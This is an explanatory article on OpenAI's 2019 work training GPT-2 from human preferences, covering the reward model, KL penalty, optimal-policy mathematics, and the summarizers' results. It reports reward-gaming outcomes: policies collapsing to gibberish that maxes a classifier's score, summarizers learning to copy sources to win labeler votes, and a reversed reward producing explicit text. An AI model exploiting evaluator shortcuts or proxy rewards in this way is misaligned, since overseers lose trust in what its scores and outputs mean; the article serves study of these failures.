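# Copied summaries and a reversed reward in OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2 from human preferences

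## How GPT-2 was trained on human choices in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. GPT-2 learned its probabilities by predicting text from the web. This training makes a model imitate what people have written, whether or not people want more text like it.

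*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train GPT-2 further on human judgments of its output. The team paid people to pick the best of several texts, trained a second network to predict the picks, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that this network scored highly. The eight authors were Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Their method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls theirs the first RLHF paper on such models. That is slightly generous, since the team cites an earlier dialogue system that learned from implicit human preferences and a concurrent project by Böhm and colleagues that learned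 a reward for summaries from human ratings.

Most earlier work on learning a reward from people had used simulated settings such as Atari games and robotics tasks. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, gives the motive as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". OpenAI expected people to express complicated values in words. Two proposals for supervising stronger AI systems, amplification and debate, also depend on language, because they deal with the reasons behind a preference. The work had a practical motive too. Researchers who trained summarizers by reinforcement learning often used automatic scores that are poor stand-ins for quality, such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

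The team chose four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from BookCorpus, a collection of books, in a "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive" way. In the two summarization tasks, it condensed news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit (the TL;DR dataset).

### The training loop

OpenAI started with the version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For the style tasks, the team first trained it further on BookCorpus in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token, so that it wrote like a novel before training on human choices began. The result is the base model, ρ. For a prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the base model continues with the text y. The model in training is the policy, π, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. It starts as an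 exact copy of ρ.

Training then went through these steps:

1. The team drew a prompt x from the dataset and had the base model write four continuations, y₀ to y₃.
2. A labeler, a paid worker whom the data company Scale AI supplied, picked the best of the four.
3. The team fitted a reward model r to the picks. This is a network that takes a prompt and a continuation and returns one number, a prediction of how much labelers would like the text.
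4. The policy wrote continuations of its own, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring text became more probable. This went on for 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt with one continuation.

Asking workers to choose among four options instead of two saves labor because they read the prompt only once. The team had also tried numerical ratings, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently.

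The reward model began as another copy of the base model, with a new, randomly initialized final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score. If S is the set of labeled examples and b the number of the text that the labeler picked, training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\dots,\,y_3,\,b)\sim S}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

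The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the labeled examples. The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the text the labeler picked. The exponential turns each score into a positive number, and the picked text's number is divided by the total for all four. If all four texts score the same, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the picked text scores 3 and the others score 0, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the picked text's score relative to the other three.

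Ziegler and colleagues print this formula without its leading minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would lower the score of the text the labeler picked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes the minus sign in its version for two texts. The omission looks like a mistake in the write-up, because the 2019 reward models did learn to favor what labelers picked.

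The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that shifting the scores by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that the later training should reach. Multiplying the scores by a constant does affect that training, which weighs them against a penalty on a fixed scale. The OpenAI team therefore rescaled the reward model's output to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the base model.

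For the last step the team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO compares the reward of each continuation with a running prediction of that reward. It makes tokens more probable when the reward exceeds the prediction and less probable when the reward is lower, and it limits how much a single batch can change the policy. In the style tasks each batch held 1,024 episodes, so 2 million episodes came to roughly 2,000 batches.

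The policy trained on 2 million texts, and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices. The team tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but could not get it to work. Keeping up performance on both tasks would have taken many passes over the small set of labels, which would have made the reward model overfit.

### The KL penalty

Training on r alone would favor any text with a high score, including text unlike anything the labelers had judged. The reward that PPO maximized was therefore a modified one:

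$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the base model give to the same continuation, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If the policy has become more likely than the base model to write y, the logarithm is positive and R falls below r. The logarithm's average over the policy's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which gives the penalty its name. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. At 6 nats, the policy gives a typical continuation of its own about 400 times the probability that the base model gives it, or about 1.3 times per token over 24 tokens.

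OpenAI's code applied the penalty token by token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide to that code, has a small example with a three-token continuation. The base model's log probabilities for the tokens are −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After one update the policy's are −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23. The differences are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, which add up to 0.26. With β at 0.15, the deduction is 0.04, so a continuation that the reward model scores at 0.40 earns 0.36 in total. (The guide writes the last step with a plus sign, where the equation for R requires a minus.)

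Ziegler and colleagues name three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, favoring varied output. It keeps the policy from moving too far from text where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because labelers judged style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. These effects come from the two terms of the split logarithm, where −β log π(y|x) rewards variety and +β log ρ(y|x) rewards text that is likely under the base model.

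Training would need a way to preserve variety even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy trained only to maximize a score does best by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They acknowledge that one might want only the best output for a summary, but they still see benefits in keeping a full distribution, such as a usable measure of the model's uncertainty.

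How far a given β lets the policy move turned out to be unpredictable. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the team therefore fixed a target distance and let a controller adjust β after each step t:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t)$$

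The error e is the relative distance from the target, and the clip function limits it to 20 percent in either direction. K_β was 0.1, so β could change by at most 2 percent per step. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and a β of 0.15 becomes 0.153. β keeps growing until the policy drifts back. When the policy is too close to the base model, β shrinks and the policy can move further away. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. For summarization, the team kept β constant, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

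Few systems still use such a controller. Lambert writes that developers moved to a small fixed β, and that several 2026 training recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. GPT-2's rewards in 2019 came only from a learned reward model. Many recent systems train instead on rewards that a program can verify, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization.

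### The policy that earns the highest reward

For any reward r and any β, one can write down the policy with the highest average R:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy shifts the base model's probabilities toward high-reward text. It multiplies the base model's probability for each continuation by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one.

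The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Solving the formula for r gives r = β log(π_opt/ρ) + β log Z. Putting this into the definition of R and averaging over the policy's output for a given prompt leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{opt}})$$

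The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise, so π_opt scores higher than any other policy.

A simple example shows the effect of β. If the base model writes a flat sentence 90 percent of the time and a cheerful one 10 percent of the time, and the cheerful one scores one point higher, the best policy at β = 1 writes the cheerful sentence 23 percent of the time. That rises to 45 percent at β = 0.5, 86 percent at 0.25, and more than 99.9 percent at 0.1. By the same calculation, a nonsense string that is a billion billion times less likely than an ordinary sentence under the base model needs a score 41 points higher to become equally likely at β = 1, but only about 4 points higher at β = 0.1.

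The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman traces versions of it in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. On that reading, the penalty is part of the goal, and PPO is one way to approximate that goal.

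### A test with a simulated labeler

To check how close PPO comes to the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues needed a reward they knew exactly. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and used its log odds that a text is positive as the true reward. A simulated labeler then always picked the continuation with the highest true reward. These runs used a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

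With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well on the true reward as a policy trained on it directly, so using a reward model learned from preferences reduced performance only slightly. However, the simulated labeler applied one criterion without error, which no group of paid workers can do.

The team also varied how far the policy could move from the base model. Policies that moved further got higher reward but wrote less natural text. The team estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them with the exponential factor. After 2 million episodes, the trained policies were still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate became impractical at large distances because the base model almost never produces the texts that would carry most of the weight.

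Then they removed the penalty. The policy produced the same string for three unrelated story excerpts, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". A second version kept only an entropy bonus, and its output varied a little more but was still gibberish, with repeated phrases like "Love this ride instantly". Both policies scored about +8.0, which means the classifier gave their output a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. The first policy had collapsed onto one text, as the argument of Korbak and colleagues predicts. The second shows that variety alone does not keep a policy writing English, which also required the other half of the penalty, the pull toward text that is likely under the base model.

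A KL penalty cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge. Training still maximizes the faulty reward, but the model stays closer to the base model. This limits the damage when undeserved scores go to text far from ordinary writing, as in the gibberish runs, but helps much less when fluent, ordinary-looking text earns them.

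### When to collect the labels

In offline collection, the simplest arrangement, labelers judge only text from the base model and make all their choices before the policy starts to train. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike what the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores may become unreliable.

To address this, the team collected labels online, meaning that labelers kept judging text from the current policy throughout training. The team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the base model and using all the labels so far. They scheduled most of the labeling early, with three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set due by the halfway point, and training paused if the labelers fell behind. The system was complicated because labeling, reward-model training and policy training were interleaved, and a bug in any of them could break all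 of it. Labels also had to come back quickly, typically in about 30 minutes according to OpenAI, which left little time to check them.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended batched collection as a middle course for future work. Researchers would collect a large round of labels, train the reward model, and train the policy against that fixed reward model before collecting the next round of labels on the new policy's text.

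### Results on the style tasks

The method worked on the style tasks. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy added 24 more. The team cut each continuation at a period between tokens 16 and 24 to give labelers something like a whole sentence. During policy training, a continuation without such a period received a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the base model's average.

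In one excerpt from the sentiment task, three frightened characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The base model continued with routine dialogue, such as someone asking to speak to the officer. In the trained model's continuation, the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

The team used 1,024 excerpts for the evaluation. Three labelers judged each one, and the majority decided the winner. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the policy trained on 5,000 offline labels won.

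| Opponent of the policy with 5,000 offline labels | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy with 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy with 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 86 percent next to the 77 percent, but the two figures come from different tasks. For sentiment, the figure against the base model is 88 percent.

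The 77 percent is perhaps the most important result, because it shows that a few thousand human choices defined a happy continuation better than a ready-made measure of positive sentiment did. Both policies in that comparison were trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for positive text, but one reward came from people reading fiction and the other from a classifier of product reviews. The classifier's influence is easy to see in the samples, as when its policy wrote "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." in the middle of an adventure scene.

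Quadrupling the number of labels did not improve results, and neither did online collection. With 1,024 excerpts, an even split can vary by about 1.6 points through chance alone, and Ziegler and colleagues add that the largest source of variation is differences between training runs, which they could not estimate. Results of 47 to 50 percent are therefore effectively ties. Performance began to drop below 5,000 labels, although 2,500 still gave good results for sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that so few were enough because models trained to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples, as earlier work had shown. Training with the simulated labeler had needed 20,000 choices or more, but that test used a smaller model and measured the exact reward, a stricter standard than winning a vote among three readers.

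The researchers point out a limitation of the 88 and 86 percent figures, which is that the judges came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained the reward model. A high score shows that the policy learned what these labelers pick, but not whether their picks match what the researchers wanted. For short, happy or descriptive continuations, the match seems to have been close enough.

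In other runs, the same training loop failed in two ways. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from their sources. In one sentiment run, a coding error reversed the objective, and the model ended up writing only sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to reject.

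## The summarizers that copied their sources

For the news task, OpenAI used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs online articles with short human-written summaries. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), a paper on an earlier summarizer, gives the average article as 781 tokens in 39 sentences and the average summary as 56 tokens in just under four sentences. The Reddit task used posts whose writers had added their own summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Some of these reference summaries are careful and others are jokes, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic" for a long post about a singer.

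Ziegler and colleagues cut each article or post to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end, and let GPT-2 continue for up to 75 tokens. For the main runs the team collected 60,000 four-way choices online. The paper compares five ways of producing a summary:

- The base model is GPT-2 with no training on summaries.
- The supervised model is GPT-2 after one pass through the dataset's training examples, in which it learned to predict the reference summaries.
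- The model trained on human choices started from the base model. It saw articles and posts during training but never a reference summary.
- The combined model started from the supervised model and then went through training on 60,000 human choices.
- Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the source, or two when three would be too long.

The supervised model had the news dataset's 287,226 training pairs to learn from, almost five times the number of human choices.

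### One article and its summaries

One test article is about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane that bad weather had grounded in Chongqing, China, during a flight around the world. The reference summary mentions the delay and adds that the flight is meant to prove the power of renewable energy.

The model trained on human choices, which Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", copied the story's first two sentences word for word. In them, the weather has grounded the plane and an overnight stop has turned into a stay of two and a half weeks. Both sentences are true, but they leave out the purpose of the flight. Lead-3 would probably have given the same summary, because adding the story's third sentence would have exceeded the length limit.

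The other models wrote their own sentences, which readers can check against the full story reprinted by the news site GantNews. The base model wrote one sentence, which wrongly shortened the delay to two weeks. The supervised model wrote three short, correct sentences about the weather, the take-off from Abu Dhabi on March 9 and the aim of the flight. The combined model wrote that the team "is taking turns flying the single-seater", but in the story the team has more than 60 members and only the two pilots take turns.

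In this case the supervised summary is arguably the best of the four, because it is accurate and covers more of the story than the copied one.

### How much the models copied

OpenAI published the percentage of summary sentences that do not appear in the source. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the share of copied sentences:

| Summaries from | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers (reference summaries) | 3.3% | 1.1% |
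| Base model | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Supervised model | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| Model trained on human choices (the copier) | 97.5% | 71.0% |
| Combined model | 30.4% | 6.0% |

Summarization researchers call a summary extractive if it is made of passages copied from the source, and abstractive if it is written in new words. The copying model's news summaries were almost purely extractive, even though nothing in its design favored copying.

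Some earlier summarizers did have a built-in copying mechanism. The one that See and colleagues built computes the probability of the next word w as

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1 - g)\,A(w)$$

V is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. A(w) is the total share of the network's attention that falls on w across all its occurrences in the article. For each word it writes, the network sets g between 0, where it can only copy, and 1, where it writes freely. On test articles g averaged 0.17, so most of the weight was on copying. The network still copied only 35 percent of its sentences whole, because it often shortened sentences or joined fragments. GPT-2 has no equivalent of g, and after training on human choices it copied whole sentences nearly three times as often.

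Copying could become dominant because the base model already copied occasionally. Copied summaries were accurate, so labelers tended to pick them, and the reward model learned to give copied text higher scores. PPO then made copying more probable.

The formula for the best policy can be used to estimate how much higher copies must score for the policy to copy most of the time. Suppose for simplicity that every summary is either a pure copy or entirely new, and that the base model copies 8.3 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the news task, copies need to score only 0.6 points higher than other summaries for the best policy to copy 97.5 percent of the time. Scores on the base model's text had a standard deviation of 1, so 0.6 is a moderate advantage. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, an advantage of about 0.12 points would raise the rate from 3.7 to 71 percent. The real advantages were probably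 larger, since PPO tends to fall short of the optimum.

The combined model's result is harder to explain. On news, the supervised model copied twice as often as the base model, so the same 0.6-point advantage should have raised the combined model's copying to about 99 percent, but it ended at 30 percent. The combined run collected its own labels and trained a separate reward model, so copies may have had a smaller advantage there, perhaps because the supervised model's own sentences gave labelers better alternatives. The KL penalty may also have limited copying if the supervised model rarely copied long passages in one piece.

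Each of these rates comes from a single training run, because repeating a run with paid labelers was expensive. Hugging Face reran the code in 2023 but aimed to reproduce only the style tasks, so its results can't be used to check these rates. The contrast between 98 and 8 percent is too large to be an accident of one run, but another run could well produce different exact figures.

### Where the copied text came from

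The summarizers sometimes started copying partway through the source. To find out when they started at the beginning, the team counted how often the first three words of a summary matched the first three words of its source, then repeated the count for sources with an uninformative opening, or preamble. For Reddit, this meant posts beginning with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". For news, it meant articles with a colon in the first three words, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown", which reads like a photo caption.

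| Summaries from | News, all 13,368 | News, 297 with preamble | Reddit, all 30,000 | Reddit, 3,762 with preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 5.1% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Base model | 10.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Supervised model | 9.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Copier | 77.6% | 1.4% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Combined model | 16.6% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |

The summarizer usually started copying at the beginning of news articles, much as lead-3 does, but it usually started later in Reddit posts. It almost never copied a preamble in either dataset.

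The base model already skipped preambles before any labeler had judged anything. The policy started as a copy of the base model, so it was very unlikely to repeat a greeting from the start. A reward model that simply favored copied text could have made the policy copy more from the rest of the post without distinguishing good sentences from bad ones. The skipped preambles therefore don't show that the reward model had learned to recognize a useless opening. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the reward model to be "smart beyond rewarding copying".

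The news counts are too small to show whether the reward model contributed anything. The rate fell about 55-fold for the copier and only tenfold for the base model, but the final rates of 1.4 and 1.0 percent represent just four and three of 297 articles. A more direct test would be to copy an article's preamble into one summary and a later sentence from the same article into another, then compare the reward model's scores for the two.

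### Copying and accuracy

The authors also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised model | 19 | 8 |
| Copier | 29 | 26 |
| Combined model | 20 | 11 |

The paper's running text gives the copier's accuracy as 90 percent on Reddit and 95 percent on news, but the counts of accurate summaries, 26 out of 30 on Reddit and 29 out of 30 on news, work out to 87 and 97 percent.

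When the supervised and combined models paraphrased, they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made the result false. The paper cites Kryściński and colleagues, who had found inconsistencies in 30 percent of samples from other supervised summarizers. That is close to the rate here, where 11 of 30 news summaries were inaccurate.

Thirty items are enough to show that the copier was more accurate. On news, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 83 to 99 percent, compared with 46 to 78 percent for the supervised model. The sample is too small to tell whether the supervised and combined models differed in accuracy. The supervised model wrote 19 accurate summaries on news and 8 on Reddit, and the combined model wrote 20 and 11.

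The paper doesn't mention blinding, which would have been difficult because anyone who has just read the article can recognize a copied summary. The authors had an interest in the results, although they had not hoped for a model that copies. They write that they felt uneasy about reporting their own judgments, and this table is the only place they report any.

Copied sentences can still mislead when they lose their context. One Reddit post about a disputed vote count gives a hypothetical example, introduced with "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes when officials reported 100. The summarizer dropped the "E.g." and copied the next few sentences, so its summary presents the invented numbers as fact.

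Later work supports the link between copying and accuracy. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions based on supplied documents, in which annotations marked the unsupported words. It measured both copy coverage, the share of an answer's tokens that belong to copied fragments, and copy density, the sum of the fragments' squared lengths divided by the length of the answer. Density is higher when the copied fragments are longer. A 50-token answer copied in one piece has a density of 50, while one made of five copied 10-token pieces has a density of 10, although coverage is 100 percent in both cases. Models that copied more, and in longer pieces, made fewer unsupported statements. This is a correlation across only six models, which differ in many other ways.

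Long and colleagues then deliberately trained models to copy. An automated process produced answers with more and less copying, filtered them for faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and turned them into pairs of better and worse answers. Training on pairs built from just 365 examples raised accuracy on FaithEval, a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, to between 89 and 93 percent, which was 12 to 25 points above the best competing method. An answer counts as accurate on this test if it agrees with the passage, even when the passage is wrong. OpenAI's 2019 accuracy check also measured only agreement with the source.

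A copied passage may be the better answer for someone who needs to know exactly what a document contains, such as a doctor consulting a medical source. But a summary also has to be selective, and a model can copy accurately while leaving out the main point.

### The ROUGE scores

Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced several scores for the overlap between a new summary and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Summarization papers usually report an F₁ score, which combines the share of the reference that the new summary covers with the share of the new summary that matches the reference. For ROUGE-1, F₁ is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

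In the Solar Impulse example, the reference summary has 27 words. The copier's summary has 53 if one splits the hyphenated words, and 16 of them match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 32/80, or 40 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The supervised summary has 32 words and 14 matches, which gives 47. If it had wrongly placed the plane in Japan instead of China, it would still have scored 44. ROUGE can also penalize good summaries. See and colleagues cite an article on human smuggling for which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary but scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference.

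The averages of the three scores over each dataset were:

| Average ROUGE score | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| Supervised model | 31.1 | 11.9 |
| Copier | 28.7 | 11.2 |
| Combined model | 31.6 | 12.5 |
| Lead-3 | 31.6 | 11.8 |

The best published system at the time reached 32.8 on news. Lead-3 did nearly as well without any training, and See and colleagues' summarizer had fallen just short of Lead-3. They suggest that this is because news articles tend to put the most important information first, and because there are many valid ways to choose three or four highlights from 39 sentences. Rewording adds still more possibilities, so a summary that copies the opening sentences has the best chance of matching the one reference.

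OpenAI's blog post reports that the combined model outperformed lead-3 on ROUGE. The model's advantage is clear on Reddit, but on news the average scores differ by only 0.05 points, and lead-3 is slightly ahead on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

The scores also don't show clearly how many labels the training needed. Ziegler and colleagues write that more labels helped on both datasets, but on news the model with 15,000 labels scored 29.6, higher than those with 30,000 (27.0) and 60,000 (28.7). Online collection seemed to help, since a model with 60,000 offline labels scored 25.6 on news, but the team warns that this gap could be mostly noise between training runs.

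On Reddit, the supervised model had a higher ROUGE score than the copier, 11.9 to 11.2, but only 8 of its 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 26 for the copier. On both datasets, the labelers preferred the copier to the supervised and combined models, even though those models had higher ROUGE scores. They also preferred the copier to the summaries people had written.

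## Why the labelers preferred copied text

Ziegler and colleagues compared the summarizers the same way they had compared the style models, by a majority vote of three labelers on each of 1,024 articles or posts. They included lead-3 and the human-written references in these comparisons. The table shows the share of articles or posts on which the summaries named first won.

| Comparison | News | Reddit |
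|---|---|---|
| Copier against references | 84% | 96% |
| Copier against base model | 91% | 96% |
| Copier against supervised model | 80% | 97% |
| Copier against combined model | 74% | 80% |
| Copier against lead-3 | 40% | 45% |
| Lead-3 against references | 89% | 97% |
| Lead-3 against supervised model | 89% | 97% |
| Lead-3 against combined model | 85% | 75% |

Copied text beat everything else, including summaries that people had written. Lead-3 did even better against the references than the copier did, and it also beat the copier. After 60,000 human choices, the labelers still liked the trained model's summaries less than the first three sentences of the source. (Lead-3 has identical results against the references and the supervised model on both datasets, which may be a coincidence or a slip in the paper's table.)

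The majority vote makes the preference look stronger than it was for any one labeler. If each of the three labelers independently prefers the copier with probability p, the copier wins the vote with probability 3p² − 2p³. A 96 percent win rate therefore corresponds to a p of about 0.88, and 84 percent to about 0.75.

Chance in the choice of articles shifts the win rates by only about 1.5 points, but they vary much more between training runs. On Reddit, the copier trained on 60,000 labels won 79 percent of the time against the one trained on 15,000, but only 40 percent against the one trained on 30,000. On news, it won 47 percent against the model trained on 15,000 labels and 62 percent against the one trained on 30,000. Lead-3's narrow win over the copier on Reddit might therefore not recur with another training run. The wins over the reference summaries are too large to be explained by differences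 between runs.

The researchers did not share the labelers' preference for copied text. In its blog post, OpenAI reports that the researchers found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, though it doesn't say how many of those summaries they had read.

### What the instructions asked for

The short written instructions for both datasets said that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad summary included information that was not in the source. For news, a summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that did not appear verbatim in the article. Labelers also learned from about 100 example comparisons by the authors, so the instructions did not define the task completely.

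Ziegler and colleagues write that they told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but never told them to penalize copying. The printed instructions have no rule about redundancy, although the examples may have conveyed one.

A copied sentence automatically complies with both written prohibitions, because it adds no information and any quotation in it is verbatim. A labeler can confirm this by finding the sentence in the source, but to judge whether a summary states the important points, the labeler has to read the source and then four summaries, which can total roughly 600 words for one choice.

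### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate, so labelers looking for accuracy rewarded the copies that the base model already wrote.

In a simplified case where 8 percent of the base model's news summaries are copies and the rest are entirely new, a set of four has a 28 percent chance (1 − 0.92⁴) of containing at least one copy. If the reward model were trained on 10,000 sets, about 2,800 would include a copy.

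Suppose that labelers pick the copy 90 percent of the time when a set contains one, and spread their other picks evenly over the remaining three summaries. Let Δ be the difference between the reward model's score for a copy and its score for any other summary. The reward model predicts the labelers' picks correctly when

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+3} = 0.9, \qquad e^{\Delta} = 27, \qquad \Delta = \ln 27 \approx 3.3$$

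The best policy multiplies the odds of copying by e^(Δ/β). In the news task, β was 0.1, so that factor is 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion. If the odds start at 8 to 92, the best policy would write something other than a copy about once in 18 trillion summaries.

The actual gap would differ because the team rescaled the scores to a variance of 1 on the base model's text. If only copying affected the score, the variance before rescaling would be 0.08 × 0.92 × 3.3², or about 0.8, and rescaling would widen the gap slightly, to 3.7. Other differences between summaries also affect the score, which shrinks the rescaled gap. If they added 4 to the variance, the gap would fall to 1.5. Even then, only about one in 280,000 of the best policy's summaries would not be copied.

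Much weaker preferences have nearly the same effect. The next table repeats the calculation for other pick rates, leaving the rescaling aside.

| How often labelers pick the copy | Score gap | Copies written by the best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 8% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 52% |
| 38% | 0.61 | 97% |
| 90% | 3.3 | more than 99.99% |

A 0.6-point advantage would account for the copier's 97.5 percent. With that advantage, labelers would pick the copy 38 percent of the time, which is a modest preference.

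Labelers who cared only about accuracy would have had a much stronger one. In the authors' check, 20 percent of the base model's news summaries were accurate. If copies are always accurate and make up 8 percent of all summaries, then about 13 percent of the uncopied ones are accurate. Imagine a careful labeler who pays no attention to copying and picks at random among the accurate summaries in a set. When a set contains one copy, this labeler picks it with probability

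$$\frac{1-(1-0.13)^4}{4\times 0.13} \approx 0.82$$

The 20 percent estimate comes from only 30 summaries, so it is rough. Still, it suggests that careful labelers following the instructions could have trained the model to copy even if they took no shortcuts.

Accuracy also helps to explain why the copier beat the base, supervised and combined models, all of which often made false statements, but it does not explain why the copier beat the references. On Reddit, most of the supervised model's summaries were inaccurate, and it lost to the copier 97 percent of the time. If labelers had been voting for accuracy, the references should have done far better, but they lost 96 percent of the time. On news, the references did slightly worse against the copier than the supervised model did.

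### Copying as a shortcut for labelers

The other explanation is that labelers chose summaries because they were copied. OpenAI writes that labelers want to work as quickly as possible and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

This would account for the references' losses, since people who write summaries rarely copy whole sentences. It also fits lead-3's success, because lead-3 always copies from the top of the source, where a labeler would find the match at once. On Reddit, lead-3 beat a model that copied only 71 percent of its sentences and usually skipped opening greetings, which lead-3 includes. On news, the copying model copied almost as much as lead-3 did, so a preference for copying can't explain much of lead-3's 60 percent there. The opening sentences of a news article may have been a better choice for a summary.

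Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the votes and from how easy copying is to check; no one observed it directly. They do not report timing the labelers or asking them how they chose, and their abstract says only that the models "may be exploiting" simple heuristics. The blog post says "likely" instead. Neither account describes how Scale AI paid the labelers, which would affect how much they gained by hurrying.

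The references also had a disadvantage unrelated to shortcuts. They summarized the full news articles, which were often longer than the 500 tokens that labelers saw. If a reference mentioned a fact from the missing part, a careful labeler would have thought it was made up and rejected the reference, as the instructions required.

Length may also have mattered. The team showed labelers model and lead-3 summaries trimmed to end between tokens 55 and 75, but left the references at their original length. In the Solar Impulse example, the copier's summary was about twice as long as the reference. Some Reddit references were jokes and would have lost to almost any sensible summary. These disadvantages could explain part of the preference for copied text. However, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that even closely supervised labelers preferred lead-3 to the news references, for reasons the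 researchers considered sound.

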